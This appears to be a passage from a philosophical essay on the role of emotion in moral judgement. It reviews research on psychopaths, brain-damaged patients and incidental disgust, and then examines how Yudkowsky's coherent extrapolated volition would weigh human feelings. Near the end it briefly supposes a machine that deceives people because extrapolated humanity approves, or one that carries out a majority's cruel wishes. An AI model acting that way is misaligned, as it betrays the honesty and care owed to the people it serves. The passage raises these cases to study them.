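The observer's reactions are hard to predict for the same reason. Kawall thinks it unlikely that an ideal observer's view of a white lie would depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He points out that admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who helped found the Catholic Worker movement, don't treat such facts as relevant. Their example is reasonable evidence about a virtuous observer, but weaker evidence about one whose interests nobody has described.

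Smith's account connects the impartial spectator much more closely with human beings. As Harman tells it, a child at first restrains himself to win the sympathy of his parents and other people. To do this he tries to see himself as they see him, and eventually he gets into the habit of imagining how an impartial spectator would see him. Because he is the one imagining and judging, if he disapproves of cheating from this point of view, the disapproval is his own and can change what he wants to do. So the moral agent cares about what the spectator cares about because he has partly become such a spectator.

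Ben-Moshe adds an account of how people come to want more than praise. For example, a mother might praise her son for a drawing that his brother made. The boy may be pleased at first, but he will probably become dissatisfied because he didn't draw it. Later, even praise for his own drawings may not be enough, because his mother is bound to like them, and he will want the opinion of somebody with no reason to flatter him. In this way he comes to want to deserve praise, and only an informed and impartial spectator can tell him whether he does.

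A spectator who develops in a particular society may share its prejudices. Harman thinks Smith's spectator leans towards conventional reactions, because people imagine themselves reacting in ways that those around them could sympathise with. A spectator who grew up among slaveholders might be fair to other slaveholders but never consider the slaves.

Ben-Moshe replies that people can outgrow a spectator of this kind. As people learn more about those their society ignores, and imagine being in their situation, they can come to see them as equals. His example is John Newton, an eighteenth-century captain of slave ships who became an abolitionist. Newton had lived among Africans and knew that much of what English people said about them was false. He also tried to imagine how it felt for men who had never seen the sea to be on a ship with captors they believed were going to eat them.

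Ben-Moshe admits that this process may not work for everyone. Newton describes a crewman who threw a slave's baby overboard because its crying disturbed his sleep. Newton was sure that any tender mother who read about this would pity the Africans, though she would know far less than the crewman about what happened on the ship.

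## Moral judgement in people with reduced or regulated emotion

Newton's crewman presumably felt very little when he threw the baby overboard, though he may well have known that other people would think it wrong. On the wide reading of "dispassionate", Firth's observer feels even less. Psychologists can't test such a being, but they have studied people who seem to have weaker emotions than most and people who are trying to calm their emotions.

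Feeling could matter to moral judgement in three ways. People may need feelings to acquire moral concepts. For example, a child may have to feel sorry for somebody she has hurt before she can grasp what "wrong" means. People may also need a feeling every time they make a moral judgement, even after they have learned the concepts. Or they may be able to judge without feeling anything, but reach different verdicts when they are upset. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. Someone who goes blind at forty still knows what "red" means, so people might need sight to learn a word but not to use it later.

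### Moral and conventional wrongs

One test of moral competence is to ask people whether an authority could make an act acceptable. According to *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014), children as young as three agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but deny that the teacher could make it fine to pull someone's hair. They treat talking in class as a conventional wrong and hair-pulling as a moral one.

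In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this task to psychopaths, people whose personality disorder typically involves callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes them as psychiatric hospital patients in the legal category of Psychopathic Disorder. Levy reports that the psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to deny that anyone could make any of the acts acceptable. One might expect them to make the opposite mistake and think that a teacher could permit hair-pulling. A popular explanation is that psychopaths don't empathise with victims, and so never learn that suffering is a special kind of reason against an act, which holds whatever any authority says. If so, people need empathy to acquire the concept of a moral wrong.

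But a patient who hopes to be released also has reason to tell a researcher that everything is wrong. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) used a forced-choice version of the task to make strategic answers harder. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with healthy people outside prison. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. Some components of psychopathy did, as did unrelated factors such as IQ. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

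Studies with other tasks support the same conclusion. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person in order to save several. Others asked people to rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save one's dying wife. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to the dilemmas and 0.10 with unusual rankings, so it accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in either. Results vary a good deal between studies. In one that Marshall and colleagues describe, psychopathic offenders judged the dilemmas much as other people did, and the researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. *Rational, emotional, or both?* suggests a reason for the variation. It found that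 different components of psychopathy had opposite links to moral decisions, which a total score could hide.

A psychopath might also pass such tests without understanding morality in the way other people do. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, imagines someone who sees only lines and colours in a still life, but who could still work out that it shows a bowl of fruit by measuring them and consulting an enormous rule book. In the same way, an offender may have learned to put acts that hurt people in the "moral" pile. Denham argues that psychopaths' deficits support the philosopher Iris Murdoch's view that people cannot judge reliably unless they respond to one another with compassion. This is a fair warning about what the tests measure, but it makes the view hard to refute, and its defenders need to say what would count as evidence of understanding if correct answers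 don't.

### Do psychopaths feel less?

Both sides usually assume that psychopaths have weak emotions. Kauppinen, for instance, suggests that psychopaths may be able to work out what other people think while sharing little or nothing of what those people feel. Recent reviews make the assumption of weak emotions much less certain.

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people whom clinicians had assessed with the standard psychopathy checklist. Only 182 of the 1,672 results (11 per cent) were statistically significant, according to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* (2025). Larger, more powerful studies had a higher share of null results than weaker ones, which suggests that some of the positive findings were flukes. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth,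 Carrington and colleagues, 2025) combined 131 results from eight studies and found no association between psychopathy and performance on emotional tasks. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) likewise found mostly null relationships between psychopathy and that brain region, which many theories of the disorder emphasise.

These findings don't prove that psychopaths have normal feelings. Counting null results doesn't show how large the average difference is, and Larsen and colleagues couldn't calculate it because so many studies left out the necessary statistics. In many of the tests, participants name the emotion on a face, and someone can recognise terror without being bothered by it. Eisenbarth and colleagues had only eight studies and excluded brain and physiological measurements.

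Doubt about whether psychopaths feel less than other people weakens any argument from their moral judgements. If they feel little and still distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, then people can make that distinction without much feeling. But if they feel roughly what other people feel, it is unsurprising that they draw the distinction as other people do.

### Dilemmas after brain damage

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, provide a better test because there is independent evidence that their emotions have changed. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six of them in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. All had suffered the damage as adults, and their intelligence was generally intact. People's skin normally sweats slightly when they are emotionally aroused,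 but this response was abnormally weak when the patients saw disturbing pictures. A neuropsychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt from interviews and relatives' reports, and gave five of the six the worst possible rating on all three.

The patients read 50 short scenarios, as did twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve with no brain damage. Eighteen scenarios had nothing to do with morality. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The remaining 21 were "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Healthy raters judged the personal actions more emotional, rating them 5.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.0 for the impersonal ones.

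The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. On the personal ones, the patients' odds of accepting the harmful act were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group. The whole difference came from thirteen hard cases, such as smothering one's baby to save others, where the ratios rose to 4.7 and 5.4. In the eight easy cases, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient rejected the act, as did nearly everyone else. Raters had found the easy cases about as emotional as the hard ones.

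Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they already knew, such as "don't harm people" and "save as many people as you can". Abandoning the baby breaks both rules. The rules conflict when smothering a baby would save other people, and most people's horror at the act then helps determine their judgement. If this is right, a person can make some moral judgements with very little social emotion, but emotion changes the verdict when rules conflict. The study can't show whether people need emotion to acquire moral concepts, because these patients grew up before the damage occurred. People whose damage dates from infancy would be a better test, though the damage would also have affected much else in their development.

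Six patients is a very small group, and some of the differences only just reached statistical significance. However, *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several later studies that found the same pattern, including some of people with other kinds of frontal damage. In one, by Moretto and colleagues, healthy people whose skin responded more strongly to a dilemma were less willing to endorse harm. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* explains that patients with ventromedial damage endorsed harm without first showing such a response.

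Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining detailed scenes, can have the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with this damage were less willing than others to harm one person to save several, and showed more arousal in skin measurements. This fits the idea that stronger emotion makes people more reluctant to do harm. It also suggests that people can feel strongly about a scene without imagining it vividly, since these patients probably imagined the scenes less fully than other people did.

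The ventromedial patients differ from ordinary people in more than having less emotion. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they also tend to ignore intentions. If Steve tries to poison his sister but picks up the sugar by mistake, most people condemn him anyway, while these patients pay more attention to the fact that she is unharmed.

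Patients with ventromedial damage do not feel less of every emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets any. These patients reject unfair offers unusually often, though a small sum is better than nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that the contrast with their answers to moral dilemmas rules out a simple explanation based on altered emotional responsiveness, and adds that the game involves real money while the dilemmas have no consequences. Koenigs and colleagues had already suggested that the patients have lost much of their compassion and guilt but control their anger badly. That may well be true, but it would make them a poor model of Firth's dispassionate judge, since they would feel little pity and still lose their temper when cheated.

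Koenigs and colleagues asked questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?", but what people say they would do can differ from what they think is right. Someone might say that they would not push the man, while thinking that pushing him would be right. The difference seems to matter at least for psychopathic traits, since *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a change only in what people would choose to do. Some of the patients' unusual answers may likewise reflect what they could bring themselves to do rather than what they thought was right.

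### Calming a feeling down

Experiments on healthy people avoid some of these problems, because the rest of the person's mind is intact. In *Liberating Reason From the Passions*, Feinberg and colleagues (2012) studied reappraisal, or thinking about a situation in a way that makes one's emotion less intense. Suppose Steve reads about a man who cooks and eats his dead dog. He feels sick, but then considers why, and reflects that he grew up with dogs as pets. He may end up less sure that the man did anything wrong.

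In three studies, participants read dilemmas about behaviour they would probably find disgusting. People with a greater tendency to reappraise made fewer judgements that simply followed their first intuition. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Do We Make Moral Judgments?* reports the same result for participants who reappraised the stories logically. Kauppinen notes that one way to reappraise something is to take a detached, third-person view of it. These participants were therefore doing something a little like what Smith's spectator does.

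These results support the claim that feeling changes verdicts, but they don't show how much of the change came from the feeling. A person who reappraises a story also thinks about it differently, and the new thoughts might change her mind even if she stayed just as disgusted. Reappraisal also reduces an emotion without removing it, so the studies can't establish whether someone who felt nothing could still make moral judgements.

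The psychologist Joshua Greene has a related theory that slow, deliberate thinking leads people to accept harming one person to save several. If so, preventing people from thinking carefully should make them less willing to accept such harm. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined experiments that tried to prevent or encourage careful thinking, with 14,003 participants in total. Some participants, for example, had to answer quickly or do another mental task at the same time. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicts but was not statistically significant, even for the personal dilemmas that should show it best. Greene's theory may still be right about the brain-damaged patients, but the idea that reason and emotion have opposite effects on moral judgement has less support than it once seemed to have.

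### Disgust from somewhere else

If weakening an emotion can change a verdict, adding one might change it too. Psychologists have often used disgust to test this, because people can feel disgusted by insects or rotting food when nobody has done anything wrong. Anger is less suitable because it is usually a response to an offence, so it may already involve a moral thought.

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) analysed 50 studies that made people feel disgust unrelated to the acts they were judging. On average, disgust made condemnation harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation. But researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect disappeared. They argue that even the uncorrected figure is best read as an upper limit, because other flaws in the experiments could have inflated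 it.

Disgust's effect on moral judgement had looked strongest for tastes and smells. In a 2011 experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, 57 people drank bitter herbal medicine, fruit punch or water, and then rated how wrong the acts in six stories were. The people who drank the medicine gave harsher ratings, by more than a standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in eleven studies with 1,137 people. The combined effects were smaller than the original ones, and none was clearly different from zero. One analysis did find harsher ratings after the medicine than after water, but not than after the punch. Ghelfi and colleagues see little or no support for the claim that a disgusting taste makes people judge more harshly.

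People who are easily disgusted do tend to be more critical. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 in data from 72,443 people. But Landy and Goodwin point out that the causation could run the other way, since a person who is strict about hygiene will notice every neighbour who fails to clean up after a dog, and so be disgusted more often. Landy and Piazza (2019), in *Re-evaluating moral disgust*, found that sensitivity to many feelings predicts extreme judgements on many subjects, not only moral ones, so some people may just react strongly to things.

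The disgust experiments are relevant to the case for a calm judge. Hume thought that an existing emotion strengthens a new one, as when Anna's anger with her boss made her furious about the vase. The results suggest that leftover feelings may affect moral verdicts less than this example implies, though a bitter drink is much milder than an afternoon of shouting. The experiments don't show that feelings about the act itself have no effect, since someone whose verdicts are unaffected by a nasty taste can still condemn a massacre because it horrifies her.

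### From human judges to an ideal one

Even if all these results were secure, they would be difficult to apply to Firth's observer, who knows every non-ethical fact, vividly imagines everyone's experiences and has no favourites. A patient who ignores intentions lacks more than emotion, and so does a callous man who cares only about himself. When either gives an unusual verdict, we can't tell whether an ideal observer without emotions would agree.

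A change in verdict also doesn't show which verdict is better. Two people could accept all of the study's data and still disagree about that. One, who thinks we should always save the greater number, may conclude that horror interferes with good judgement and that the brain-damaged patients judge the bridge case better than the rest of us. The other, who agrees with Rawls that one person's gain can't simply make up for another's loss, may conclude that the patients no longer notice something important. If each then chose a judge by its verdict on the man on the bridge, Harrison could fairly accuse both of fixing the result in advance.

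The patients who refused to abandon the baby had learned the rule against harming people while their emotions were normal, in a society of people who mostly cared about such harm. Their refusal therefore doesn't show that a judge without feelings could manage even the easy cases. Psychopaths can also learn from other people which acts count as moral wrongs. Denham's man with the rule book can say that the painting shows a bowl of fruit, but somebody who could see the fruit probably helped to write the book. An ideal observer can't take its verdicts from people with feelings, because the theory uses the observer's reactions to explain what makes those verdicts correct.

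## Emotions and desires as the raw material of extrapolated volition

Unlike an ideal observer, a machine that extrapolates volition has to derive its verdicts from people who have emotions. Yudkowsky describes the extrapolation as involving the whole psychology of human decision-making, including emotion, moral argument and the ideas people pick up from one another, because all of these affect what people choose.

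Some people asked Yudkowsky why anyone should care about extrapolated volitions. He answered that if they thought a machine should care about something else, a human brain had produced that opinion too, so the extrapolation would already take it into account. Anna, for instance, may believe that promises matter whatever anybody wants. The machine would extrapolate her belief along with everything else about her. If there were an argument for her belief that every open-minded person had to accept, extrapolated humanity would accept it, but Yudkowsky doubts that there is one. Anna can fairly complain that he treats her belief as one opinion among billions, when she believes that opinions don't settle the matter.

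Feelings supply many of the desires that go into the extrapolation, as well as people's reactions to its possible results. People who distrust humanity often imagine something awful that extrapolated humanity might want, and then say "Yuck". Yudkowsky replies that the extrapolation goes through the part of them that says "Yuck", not the part that imagined the outcome. This is reassuring as long as most other people would react the same way.

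A person's feelings can also differ from his desires. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits these choices, so his desires don't determine which pizza to bring him. It could help to work out which he would enjoy most. But if he is a vegetarian, bringing him pepperoni isn't helpful, even if he would enjoy it most. So enjoyment can guide the choice when his desires don't, but it doesn't override his convictions.

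### Why a list of principles is not enough

Yudkowsky thinks that giving the machine a few good moral principles instead would go badly, even if the programmers managed to make the machine follow them. He mentions the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from death, pain and distress without regard for their liberty.

He explains the problem with a sum. Let x be a possible outcome, and write its value to a person as

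U(x) = U1(x) + U2(x) + … + U245(x),

where each term stands for one human drive. The exact number doesn't matter, since his point is only that there are hundreds. He also grants that human psychology doesn't really run on sums like this. A programmer with ten principles gives the machine at best ten terms, V1 to V10, which are rough copies of U1 to U10. The machine will go wrong wherever a copy doesn't match its original, and it will ignore U11 to U245 completely.

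Leaving out some human drives can reverse the verdict on a plan. In an invented example, locking everyone in a padded room might score +5 for safety, −20 for liberty and −10 for company. Someone with all three drives gives the plan −25 and is appalled by it, while a machine with only the drive for safety gives it +5 and carries it out.

In practice, Yudkowsky says, people who propose such lists want to give the machine ten statements that sound right to humans, and don't even try to copy ten drives. A nursing student who hears "never hurt a patient" understands that she may still give injections, because she cares about patients and can see what the rule is for. A machine without anything like her feelings has only the words to go by. People overlook this because they normally explain their principles to other people, who share their emotions.

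A longer list would be better but probably still incomplete. Arbital gives the example of the philosopher William Frankena, whose list of things that are good in themselves begins with life, consciousness, health and various pleasures, and continues for about 25 more items. According to the page, even this list is certainly incomplete, and the only way to complete it is to study human minds.

Firth's phrase "otherwise normal" likewise brings in human psychology without listing its drives. But the argument from missing drives shows only that a short list leaves out things people value, not that every drive should be included. Spite, for example, is a human drive, and a machine without it might serve people better.

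### What knowledge does to a feeling

Knowing more, the first of Yudkowsky's improvements, will change some feelings without anyone having to choose which. In the essay *Feeling Rational* (2007), he judges an emotion by the beliefs it rests on and by whether the person reached them in a way that tends to lead to the truth. If an iron is coming towards your face, it is a mistake to be calm because you believe it is cool when it is hot, or afraid because you believe it is hot when it is cool. On this view, calm is an emotional state that the facts may or may not support, which is a problem for anyone who treats it as the neutral condition from which a judge should start.

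Better information can also make feelings stronger. People sometimes avoid a painful feeling by avoiding the facts that would cause it. Steve may skip every article about a famine because he knows they would upset him. A Steve who knew more would be more upset than the real one, so extrapolated people need not be less emotional than actual people.

Knowing more about oneself can weaken a feeling. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and thinks he does so out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would give up the campaign because he doesn't want to act out of bitterness. Someone who was happy to be bitter could read the same printout and go on campaigning.

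Facts don't always determine what to feel, either. *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a reply to *Feeling Rational*, objects that the standards for rational belief don't apply to emotions. An example in the original essay supports this objection. If a goblin ties your shoelaces together, you may be angry or, if you are very phlegmatic, not angry at all, but you will expect the same knots either way. The essay and the reply can both be partly right, since knowing that there is no goblin would remove your reason for anger, even though the goblin's existence doesn't determine how angry you should be.

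### Human and humane

Knowledge leaves some unwelcome feelings in place, so Yudkowsky also distinguishes what is "human", or what people are, from what is "humane", or what people, being human, wish they were. A father who shouts at his children may wish he were more patient. The extrapolation is supposed to follow this humane wish rather than his human temper. Both belong to him, so the machine doesn't need a standard from outside. Yudkowsky's own example is Fred, who hates Steve but hopes to outgrow his hatred.

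Emotions also serve as warnings. Yudkowsky wants the machine to anticipate what people would later regard with horror and avoid it: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." With moral progress in mind, he asks which ordinary present-day practices will seem as bad as making black Americans sit at the back of the bus, which many people in 2004 could still remember. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

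Yudkowsky gives a warning from people's extrapolated selves more weight than a request. If people's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand, he thinks this is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. As the extrapolation goes further, the machine should put less trust in instructions to do particular things, but it should still listen carefully to warnings such as "Yikes! Don't do that!"

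However, horror is not always a good warning. Much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800, and Yudkowsky thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He is sure that any good future will contain something that shocks people today, so he can't give a veto to everything that horrifies people now. He counts only the horror of people who know more and have had longer to think.

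That makes the veto depend on how people's feelings change during the extrapolation. A society that slowly became callous might never scream, because by the time it did something terrible, nobody would mind. A machine that checked only the end of that process would find no objection. Yudkowsky hopes that people's wish to be better will prevent this, but the wish would have to last throughout the extrapolation.

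### Counting how strongly people feel

When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the strength and clarity of the wishes matter as well as the number of people who hold them. Yudkowsky says that coherence increases when people back their wishes "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". It decreases when others oppose them, though muddled opposition counts for less. A wish is muddled if it contradicts itself, as when someone doesn't want a banana if he gets one but complains if he doesn't. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent.

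He gives no formula, but we can make one up to illustrate. Imagine a town of a hundred people, in which sixty would quite like fireworks every night, though many of them would also complain about the noise. Ten are terrified of explosions, and thirty don't care. Let each side's weight be the number of people multiplied by the strength of their wish and by its clarity, from 0 (completely muddled) to 1 (perfectly clear).

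| | People | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For nightly fireworks | 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Against | 10 | 6 | 1 | 60 |

The ten win easily. With these numbers, they would win as long as each of them cared more than three times as much as each supporter. If the machine ignored how strongly people cared, the fireworks would go ahead by 30 to 10, even after the deduction for muddle.

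The phrase "or more settled philosophy" allows calm convictions to count as well as agitated ones. A settled philosophy can work like one of Hume's strong but calm passions. A lifelong pacifist may calmly oppose a war, and her opposition can count as much as that of someone frantic with fear. But Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to weigh settled philosophy against emotion, and a machine would need some way to do so.

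Extrapolation would also need to compare one person's feelings with another's. If it measured only their intensity, it would give extra influence to people who feel strongly about everything. Strong emotions can also bias people's beliefs, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in reply to *Feeling Rational*. Extrapolation would correct some of these biases, but the strength of a feeling is still a poor guide to how much weight it deserves.

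One remedy is to put everybody on the same scale. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, examines a method that scores every possible outcome for each person, then stretches or shrinks each person's scores until everyone's scores have the same spread. This gives enormous power to a man who wants one exact outcome and regards every other as equally worthless, because nearly all his scores are the same and the method stretches them a great deal.

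Suppose there are a hundred billion billion possible outcomes, and an ordinary person finds half of them good and half bad. If the machine rescales everyone's scores to a standard deviation of 1, the gap between a good and a bad outcome is 2 points for the ordinary person. For the man with one wish, the gap between his favourite and the rest is about ten billion points. He can therefore offset roughly five billion people who all think his favourite outcome is bad. He need not feel anything more intensely than they do, because the rescaling gives a narrow desire the same effect as a strong one.

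Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules of coherence before he had finished writing. He realised that he had confused the question of how to begin the process with the question of what kind of world people might like to live in afterwards. He decided that the rules about coherence and influence mainly concerned the second question, so he made them optional, to be included in the starting procedure only if they didn't make that procedure hard to replace. He worried that people who had to compromise over every change would never get far from the programmers' first attempt.

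The starting procedure still has to combine the wishes of billions of people somehow, and if strength of feeling doesn't count, the ten people in the town are no longer protected from the fireworks.

### Do hatreds cancel out?

Yudkowsky argues more hopefully that people's wishes will agree. The hatreds between Israelis and Palestinians, or between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, oppose one another, he says, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up like light waves in a laser. If he is right, a machine that combined everybody's feelings would end up with mostly love, even if there was plenty of hatred to begin with.

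The two hatreds don't strictly cancel, though, because "hurt the Catholics" and "hurt the Protestants" are compatible wishes, and a machine could grant both. It grants neither because both groups also want to avoid being hurt. Suppose a town has fifty people on each side, and each person's wish to hurt the other side has a strength of 1, while their wish to avoid being hurt has a strength of 3. Hurting either group then has a weight of 50 in favour and 150 against, so the machine leaves both alone.

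If the numbers are instead ninety and ten, the weight in favour of hurting the ten is 90, and the weight against is only 30. The ten could still outweigh the majority if each objected with a strength of 10, for a total of 100. Yudkowsky also says that it should be easier to counter a wish than to get it carried out, which would help the ten, but a small enough minority will lose under any fixed advantage of this kind. The majority's hatred doesn't cancel out, because they all hate the same people.

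Hatred can even unite people who agree about little else. Althaus, who writes about the dangers of fanaticism, calls it "an extremely powerful and unifying force". He worries that shared resentment of Western secular democracy holds together an alliance between governments that ought to be ideological enemies, such as Iran's theocrats and China's communists. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies fanatical ideologies, which divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800.

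Love doesn't always add up across people, either. If two mothers each want the last seat in a lifeboat for their own child, their wishes conflict as directly as any two hatreds. Gandhi's love adds to King's because both of them love everyone. Wishes combine well when people want the same thing, whether the feeling behind them is kind or cruel. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because people can share contempt for a powerless group as easily as they can share a general compassion.

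Yudkowsky can reply that hatred would fade as the extrapolation went on. He expects some conflicts to rest on mistakes of fact, and others to come from impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were. This is plausible for someone who hates his neighbours because of a rumour, but *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* gives reasons to doubt it for others. Fanatics deliberately resist changing their views, and so do people who endorse their own malevolence on reflection, so both fanaticism and malevolence might survive even a long period of idealisation.

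How much damage the remaining hatred does depends on how wishes are combined. Many voting rules choose the option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a majority of 51 per cent who agree about everything and have a mild wish to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Under such a rule, the majority would get its wish despite barely caring about it. In ordinary politics, people would not act on such a mild wish, because doing so might start a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful machine could carry it out at no risk to the majority.

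Arbital suggests a kind of parliament instead, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea for people unsure which moral theory is true. Each person's representative would have limited influence and could use most of it on whatever that person cared about most. A few people who felt strongly about animals could then protect them from a majority who didn't much mind either way.

In Bostrom's version, the members negotiate as if a vote drawn at random might decide everything. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, pointed out that this rewards hatred. Arbital now carries a note in which Yudkowsky accepts the objection and works through an example. One per cent of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth +1, hell is worth −100 and nothing at all is worth 0, then an ordinary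 person who faces the random draw can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99 per cent would be better off giving the hateful few all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. The worse the harm people want to do, the more they can demand. Removing the lottery would take away this power, but it would again let a narrow majority do whatever it wanted.

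Cederborg's own remedy filters the wishes before combining them. Under the rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the machine counts a wish about Steve only if the wish shows concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. This would keep most of the love and remove most of the hatred, whoever is in the majority. But if Steve robs Anna, her wish that he go to prison may not count, since she isn't thinking of his well-being and he is unlikely to approve. The rule would also admit wishes that show too much concern for people's well-being, as the robots in *With Folded Hands* did.

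### If most people are not nice

Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that only 20 per cent of people are nice, or would become nice under extrapolation. Ordinary selfishness would keep the rest from voting for their own misery, but they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. Indifference, without any hatred, would be enough for them to vote this way, because the rule wouldn't harm them and the victims, who don't exist yet, have no vote.

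Yudkowsky refuses to write protections into the machine beforehand, because he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. If a right seems inalienable to somebody, the machine can learn this only from that person's mind, and most other people may not share the perception. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, objects that his proposal is "volitional all the way down". If extrapolated humanity approved of a well-meant deception, the machine would deceive people. The paper proposes instead a few fixed requirements, such as honesty, accuracy and predictable rules, that no wish could override. Unlike ten commandments, these limits don't have to stand in for everything people value. But an honest and predictable machine could still torture the beings in Yudkowsky's example, so the limits don't replace concern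 for others.

Yudkowsky is more willing to let someone stop the process than steer it. A "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He allows this because the judge could not adjust the outcome to suit anybody: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In Arbital's version, the judge is a volunteer in a room full of explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only that the judge refused.

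A Last Judge would need feelings but would also need to mistrust them. Yudkowsky pictures one who sees weeping parents who have lost their children, reads the philosophical justifications for their loss, and has to decide whether to shut the machine down. A judge who felt nothing might be too easily persuaded. But one who stopped everything that horrified him might stop a good future too. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks, who might have rejected a good future because it had no glorious deaths in battle. A Last Judge is also no substitute for choosing a good aim to begin with, as Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*.

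If the answer is no, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try extrapolating something else, such as an idealised generic human being, perhaps with "an initial push toward altruism", or an imaginary civilisation made up of the nicest 1 per cent of people. The altruistic version is close to Campbell's benevolent observer but keeps the rest of a human psychology, which makes it more like Firth's observer with compassion restored.

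It also invites Harrison's complaint about rigging the election. Programmers who add altruism because they dislike what real people want are choosing the voter to get the result they prefer. Yudkowsky recognizes this danger and calls it gerrymandering. He would allow the programmers about three attempts, which limits their influence to a choice among three outcomes, and he thinks a team that needed many more would be incompetent.

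Arbital describes a later plan that adds less. The machine first extrapolates everyone's wishes, then checks whether the people who contributed to the project would accept the result, judging by their extrapolated wishes. If they would not, it starts again and leaves out the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would care nothing for anyone else. If the contributors would reject the new result by the same test, the machine shuts down. A person whose selfish side is left out has little ground to call this unfair, because that side of him would have left out everyone else. The plan lets a person's desires count only to the extent that he has compassion, and it doesn't give him any that he lacks.

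## Three tests for which emotions count

A machine that leaves out part of a person's character needs a way to tell which part, and so does a philosopher who describes an ideal judge. Firth defines his observer as having no emotions about particular individuals as such. Richard Brandt, who once held a theory like Firth's, later proposed exposing people's desires to the facts and keeping the ones that remain. Yudkowsky relies mainly on what people themselves want to keep.

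### Desires that survive the facts

Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A fact is relevant if being aware of it would change the desire. Brandt wanted the test to contain no value judgements, so nobody scolds the person or tells her what she ought to want. He called the process "value-free reflection".

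The therapy needn't teach anyone anything new. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter that criticises the theory, gives the example of a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds sixty too far away to worry about. If he kept picturing himself at sixty, he might lose his desire to start smoking.

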